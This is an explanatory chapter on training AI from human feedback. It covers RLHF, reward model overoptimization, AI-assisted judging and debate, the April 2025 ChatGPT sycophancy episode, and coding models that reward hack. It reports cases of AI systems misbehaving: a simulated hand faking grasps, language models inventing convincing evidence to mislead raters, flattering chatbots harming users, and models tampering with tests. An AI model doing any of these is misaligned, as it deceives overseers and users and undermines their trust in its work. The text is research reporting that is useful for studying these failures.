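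In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask for help in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of going for the coin. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, stood in for a human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second chose its next action. The researchers tested each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the methods when they asked equally often.

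In the simplest methods, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take. With each of the five measures of uncertainty the researchers tried, it collected more coins than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin. It seldom asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the real difference from training.

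The researchers then used a separate network to measure how much each scene differed from those in training. This worked slightly better when the network received the game's images, and better still when it received the agent's internal representation of them (the numbers the agent's own network computes from each image). Even so, asking for help at random did about as well as this detector and clearly better than asking when uncertain. This is probably because random requests brought help early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

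### Why the agent did not notice the coin

The researchers achieved better timing by training two further programs to decide when to ask, this time directly on levels with moved coins. Developers could not normally do this before deployment. Both programs did far better than asking at random. The one that received the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

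Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably did not include the coin. During training, the agent could earn every reward by running right, without representing the coin. A level with a moved coin therefore looked ordinary to it. This problem is harder to fix than the fish classifier's overconfidence, because no measure of uncertainty can recover information that the network has discarded. Training on some levels with moved coins would probably make the network represent the coin, but the agent would then need much less help on such levels.

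The experiment tested only one type of agent in one game, and a network trained on a wider range of tasks may discard less. Even so, developers could check any method of asking for help by comparing it with random requests made at the same rate.

The experiment also used a supervising agent that was always available and answered at once, and the researchers did not penalise the learner for taking up its time. Human helpers are slower and less consistent, as the simulated robot corrections showed, and a remote assistant has given a wrong answer to a Waymo robotaxi that asked for help.

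## The simulated hand that seemed to grasp: learning from human comparisons

An overseer who takes control of a robot has to know what the robot should do instead. Comparing two attempts is easier, because the overseer only has to recognise the better one. Few people could control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot well enough to make it do a backflip, or write a formula that defines a good backflip, but most people can see which of two attempts looks more like one.

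*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons to train deep neural networks on much harder tasks than earlier work of this kind had managed. Its method became the basis of RLHF, which chatbot makers later adopted.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
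2. Software picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person marks the better clip, calls the two equally good, or skips the pair as impossible to compare.
3. The reward model, which is a separate neural network, trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model gives each moment of behaviour a score, and a clip's score is the sum over its moments. Nobody tells the model what the scores should be. It has to find scores that would explain people's choices, using a rule called the Bradley–Terry formula. If two clips have scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

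P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

For scores of 2 and 1, this gives

e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73.

Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training then adjusts the scores to make the actual choices more probable. The model's error is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses clip 1, and about 1.31 if they choose clip 2, so the unexpected choice changes the scores more.

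People also click the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71. Without this allowance, one careless answer about a pair with an obvious winner would count as strong evidence.

### What a few hundred comparisons taught

The researchers tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games that already had a correct reward. They hid this reward from the agent and used it only to check the results. They also taught the agent some behaviours for which no reward existed.

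| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflip | 900 | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned with under an hour of feedback |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Succeeded much of the time, but changes of background confused the agent |

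Raters typically took three to five seconds per comparison and saw less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. For the backflip, under an hour of human time guided about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip, which produced a less elegant flip than the one trained from comparisons.

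Human feedback occasionally worked better than a game's score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points. Raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

The feedback had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only from clips of early, unskilled play, so its reward estimates were unreliable once the agent improved. DAgger, the imitation method that collects expert labels on the learner's own mistakes, addresses the same problem.

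### The hand in front of the camera

In another task, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to stop in front of the object, in a position that looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Raters approved, so training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

The raters had answered honestly, the reward model had predicted their answers, and the policy had earned the reward. But people can reward only what looks right to them, so the raters approved fake grasps and the reward itself was wrong. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal. Here, the raters needed more information about the scene. Training with more kinds of object, or hiring more raters to look at the same misleading picture, would not have helped.

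They also needed somebody to notice the trick. That is fairly easy with a hand and a ball, but much harder with a long computer program or an argument about an unfamiliar text. Chatbot users can make a related mistake when they rate flattery highly.

### Language models that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same failure in language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote code to solve a problem. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

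The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

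The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests available.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
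|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After RLHF, the reading model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

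This looks like the grasping hand, but a later re-examination casts doubt on how typical the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training could mainly make its answers sound more correct.

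Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages and used a newer model. With these and some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance and reward hacking did not return, so the missing text may not fully explain the earlier reward hacking. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

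The original researchers stand by their claim. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real judges, who lack the time to check long texts. They also point out that popular training software commonly shortens its inputs.

The human results are still good evidence that people approve more wrong answers after a model trains on a reward that cannot check the truth, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the reward model has the relevant facts. In the original study, too, when Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. Supplying the passage seems to have helped with the reading task in roughly the same way that the white lines helped with the hand.

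### When the score rises and quality falls

Even if every human judgement were right, the reward model would still predict some of them wrongly. A policy that trains against it for long enough tends to exploit those errors. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality reward model overoptimization.

Measuring overoptimization with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimization.

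The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers plotted this against the distance d between the current model and the starting one, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β how quickly the proxy's errors spoil them. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold score is back at its starting level at d = e^(α/β), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far.

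Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5:

| Distance from the starting model (d) | Gold score relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

A developer who could see only the proxy score would think the model at a distance of 10 was the best of the five.

Developers can also leave the policy's weights unchanged, generate n answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-n. Its curve was R(d) = d(α − βd). The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

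The fall is another effect of distribution shift. The proxy learns from the starting model's answers, but training moves the policy towards answers of a different kind. Gao and colleagues give an example in which longer answers were always better among the training examples, so the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Comparisons of chat replies may also not cover tasks where a model uses tools, as developers of coding agents later found.

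Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

### The penalty for drifting away

Developers commonly try to limit the damage by charging the policy for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

reward model score − λ × KL divergence,

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to where it began. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance, models trained with and without it had about the same gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

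If the penalty only slows the model's changes, the developer still has to decide how large to make it. Developers working with real raters have no gold curve to consult, and a very large λ would prevent useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Fresh feedback should help more. If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model at k evenly spaced stages, the fitted curve gains βd log k under some simplifying assumptions. In the invented example, four stages would raise the gold score at a distance of 5 from 0.98 to about 4.4. This is only a prediction from the formula, but it agrees with what happened in Pong, where early feedback alone was not enough.

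The gold model stands in for the raters, so these experiments leave out the raters' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues make this point, with the grasping hand as their example. A reward model that perfectly predicted the raters' approval would still have rewarded the fake grasp.

### What newer research has added

The rise and fall also appears outside the original form of RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

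Some developers now replace overall preferences with rubrics, written lists of what a good answer should contain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that rubrics can fail in the same way. On difficult medical questions outside the training set, a model's true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its proxy score rose to 72%.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model trained on a proxy reward began to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors.

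The decline is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount is inaccurate but harmless, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour bad behaviour that the policy can learn to produce.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a policy can usefully drift for a given number of comparisons, which the 2022 work had left unclear. In their mathematical model, the improvement in true reward can be no greater than

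σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of them relevant to a given prompt, and σ measures how much the possible answers vary in quality. If 2pM is 1,000, its logarithm is about 6.9 and the ceiling is 3.7σ. Allowing K to exceed 6.9 cannot raise that ceiling and risks overoptimization. With a thousand times as many comparisons, the logarithm doubles but the ceiling rises only to 5.3σ.

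The general form of this rule closely fitted the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. The labels again came from a large reward model, not people. The rule gives developers a reason to relax the drift penalty as they collect more data, but it also suggests that more comparisons of the same kind bring rapidly diminishing returns.

### Giving human judges AI assistance

Many researchers hope that AI systems can help people judge work they could not assess alone. A second model might flag that the hand is not touching the ball, or that a quotation does not appear in the passage. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this kind of help, but warns that raters given a persuasive explanation may defer to it.

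*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found evidence of that. When an AI assistant showed raters its verdict and reasoning on a fact-checking task, they did worse than unaided raters on the examples the assistant had got wrong. Showing them only search results, or a debate between two sides, neither helped nor hurt. The researchers suspect that raters may have ignored this material.

Other studies of debate are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The benefit was largest, at 15.2%, for people who held mainstream beliefs.

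Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, designed so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken general belief. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The gain is substantial, but random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. The best result, 65.3%, came from combining the votes of several people.

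When AI models acted as judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. So developers cannot assume that assistance that helps people will also help an AI judge that replaces them.

All these experiments tested judges on fixed material. Training is a harder test because the policy adapts to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its verdicts became less reliable as training went on. The score rose while accuracy fell, as in the experiments with proxy reward models.

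The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy also held up with further training, which was more useful than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

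The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words stopped this but left less room for careful explanation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes a related risk for human raters, since AI critics help them find real flaws but sometimes invent others.

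### Judging work without an answer key

Mathematics problems and reading questions have known answers, so researchers can tell whether assistance helps. Human judgement matters most where there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can choose between proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them, four to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality.

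Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions warning against this.

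TASTE measures whether a model can replace an expert, not whether it can help one. A model that is bad at judging overall quality might still spot a flaw in an experiment, but its verdict would be a poor guide for a rater inclined to defer to it.

The human judgements were also much less consistent than the 77% suggests. Before any discussion or selection, researchers from different pairs agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, so a reward model trained on those first opinions would have learned mostly noise. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, but Baig and colleagues had only 65 such comparisons out of 353. Across all confidence levels, discussion did not raise agreement.

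Such judgements also take longer. The raters who taught the backflip needed a few seconds per comparison, whereas four specialists each spent about half an hour on every set of three research proposals.

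## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: learning from users' ratings

In April 2025, users' ratings helped make ChatGPT worse, even though chatbot users can read a whole reply before they rate it. The raters who approved the simulated hand's fake grasp, by contrast, could not see the scene properly.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that ChatGPT told a user who had jokingly proposed opening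 a café for soggy cereal that the idea "has potential". Their investigation for The New York Times drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Users complained right away. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

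### How small changes can tip the balance

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal carries.

The simplest way to combine two signals is a weighted average. If user approval has weight w and a main signal has the rest, an answer's total reward is

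(1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval.

OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights, so this example uses invented numbers. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

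The totals are equal when 0.8 − 0.5w = 0.5 + 0.4w, which gives w = 1/3. The flattering answer scores higher when approval has more than a third of the weight. Training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, so raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 makes training favour the flattering answer instead of the other one, even though the individual scores stay the same.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

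To see how that can happen in the invented example, suppose two changes each give a fifth of the weight to a signal that favours flattery as strongly as user approval does. With either change alone, w is 0.2 and the candid answer still scores comfortably higher. The flattering answer scores higher only when both changes are made and w reaches 0.4, so a developer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

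OpenAI called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

ChatGPT's memory feature may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues later tested 14 models on messages designed to invite undeserved agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

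### Why the review did not stop the update

Before a launch, OpenAI ran candidate models on fixed sets of test questions, checked them for safety, and had experienced staff talk to them at length. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new model and the company compared their reactions with other users'.

The model generally did well on the fixed tests, and the trial users seemed to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI released did best of several candidates in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

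The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on those same ratings. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them, whether it gets them by being useful or by flattering people.

Some of the staff who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. The team responsible for ChatGPT's manner found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and staff set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable figures from users despite the unease of a few specialists, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in the independent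 commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

The evidence on both sides of that decision came from human judgement. The trial users were reacting to answers addressed to them, which often praised their ideas. The testers were assessing the model's general manner against written guidelines and had less reason to enjoy the praise. But the users' reactions came as statistics, which are easier to defend than a feeling that something is off. The experts were not the only good judges, since users' complaints got the update withdrawn.

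### How strongly people prefer agreement

Researchers had warned about this weakness in human feedback before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but the effect was small. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

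They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. For each, a user stated the misconception, and the model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with it and answers that corrected it. The agreeable answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

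Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes reflect difficulty in spotting falsehoods more than a liking for flattery.

More recent work suggests that the general preference for agreement is weak. Agreement is often deserved, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta had an AI grader judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid in three datasets of human preferences. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which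 recruited people in five countries in order to study differences in values.

Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The datasets contain different conversations as well as different raters, so this difference can't be attributed to the raters alone. Still, it suggests that developers can reduce the problem by changing whom they ask for ratings and how they ask. Thumbs-up ratings are probably closer to Chatbot Arena's votes, because the person rating the answer is usually the person it is about.

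Most sycophancy may begin before models are trained on human ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

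This weakens the common claim that human feedback is the main cause of sycophancy, and means removing user ratings would leave much of the sycophancy in place. But the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The study also concerns where sycophancy starts, while the question in April 2025 was why an already somewhat agreeable model became much more so.

### What agreeable answers do to people

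Flattery from a chatbot can influence the people who use it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds of conversation, with a chatbot made to be either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version came away about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

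The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so it was not an extreme case. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 such models, the AI cleared the user of blame in 51% of disputes where readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Users of a sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, but it appeared within only three weeks.

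*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results from an experiment with 1,500 people. Each person faced ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They stated which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who consulted the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to move people further apart.

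Conlon and Schwardmann think that even slanted advice contains useful facts and counterarguments, and that regular users allow for the slant. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less but still left them no further apart than having no chatbot did.

These findings are compatible, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a more candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared one with no adviser. A sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still worse than a candid one. People may also be easier to sway about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment.

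Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, and some occurred outside the few days of the April update. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. The company kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

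### Approval in the moment and lasting interests

In its first statement, OpenAI attributed the problem to a focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a user's reaction just after reading an answer. If the answer encourages a bad business idea or a needless quarrel, the harm comes weeks later and is never counted in the reward. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. In the rare cases where a conversation undermined a user's ability to make decisions, the user tended to rate it positively at first.

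OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, weighting long-term satisfaction heavily. This should reduce flattery that people tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. The April model had already done well on daily return visits. Participants in the three-week study also kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one, while reporting less satisfaction with the people around them. To protect users' lasting interests, developers probably need to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether the advice was correct or worked out.

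More flattery does not always seem to bring higher ratings. In the decision experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had each participant use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy questions or improve an email. Neither of the two flattering versions received significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model. A version instructed to put accuracy first received significantly lower ratings for respect and satisfaction. In a separate test where a simulated user kept challenging its answers, that version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model.

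This evidence suggests that approval rises with agreeableness up to roughly the level of today's ordinary models, then levels off or falls. If so, training on ratings would work against efforts to make chatbots more candid, but would not make them ever more flattering. The evidence on personal advice fits this pattern less well. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, typically because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to.

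### Remedies since April 2025

OpenAI changed its launch process first. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the impressions of staff who talk to a model, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good.

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI then graded answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal in training. In the invented example, suppose the main signal and user approval each have a weight of 0.4, and the new signal has a weight of 0.2. If the new signal gives the candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.2, the totals are 0.62 and 0.60. The candid answer wins, although approval has as much weight as the main signal.

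GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, and its reasoning model scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. But if OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, the model may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery those graders detect.

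Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI updated the model again in October 2025 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update cut the number of answers falling short of OpenAI's standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

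But some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company that has corrected its reward signal can still face commercial pressure to make its chatbot agreeable again.

Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose written criteria either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to playing them down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

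### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Anthropic has also reported a decline in sycophancy. It collected about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and examined those where people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then added training data on personal guidance, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in conversations about relationships. Sycophancy also fell in other kinds of conversation.

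The decline is less steady across the industry. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy scores across three generations of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment, and newer models did not tend to be more sycophantic than older ones.

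## Coding models that learned to cheat: safety training on chat and on agent tasks

The users who rated ChatGPT's flattery were rating conversation, but AI companies now also train models for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions with tools, such as editing files and running programs. A model that has learned to behave well in conversation may not behave well when it has tools, so human feedback may have to cover both. Anthropic researchers tested this on a model that had learned to cheat at programming.

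Programming suits reinforcement learning because software can do the scoring. The model writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes a set of tests. Sometimes a model can make the tests pass without solving the problem, for instance by tampering with them. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. As early as December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game-playing agent that steered a boat and put collecting reward ahead of other measures of success. In this case, unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself was at fault.

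### How the model learned to cheat

Cheating on a programming test is minor in itself, but researchers worry about it partly because of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. In the first demonstration, models trained on code with undisclosed security flaws praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

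Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, suggested a reason in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chatbot plays the character of an assistant. An assistant who sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a strange character that hardly appears in the model's training text. A generally malicious character fits the same examples and is more common there. Evans added that nobody has a full explanation.

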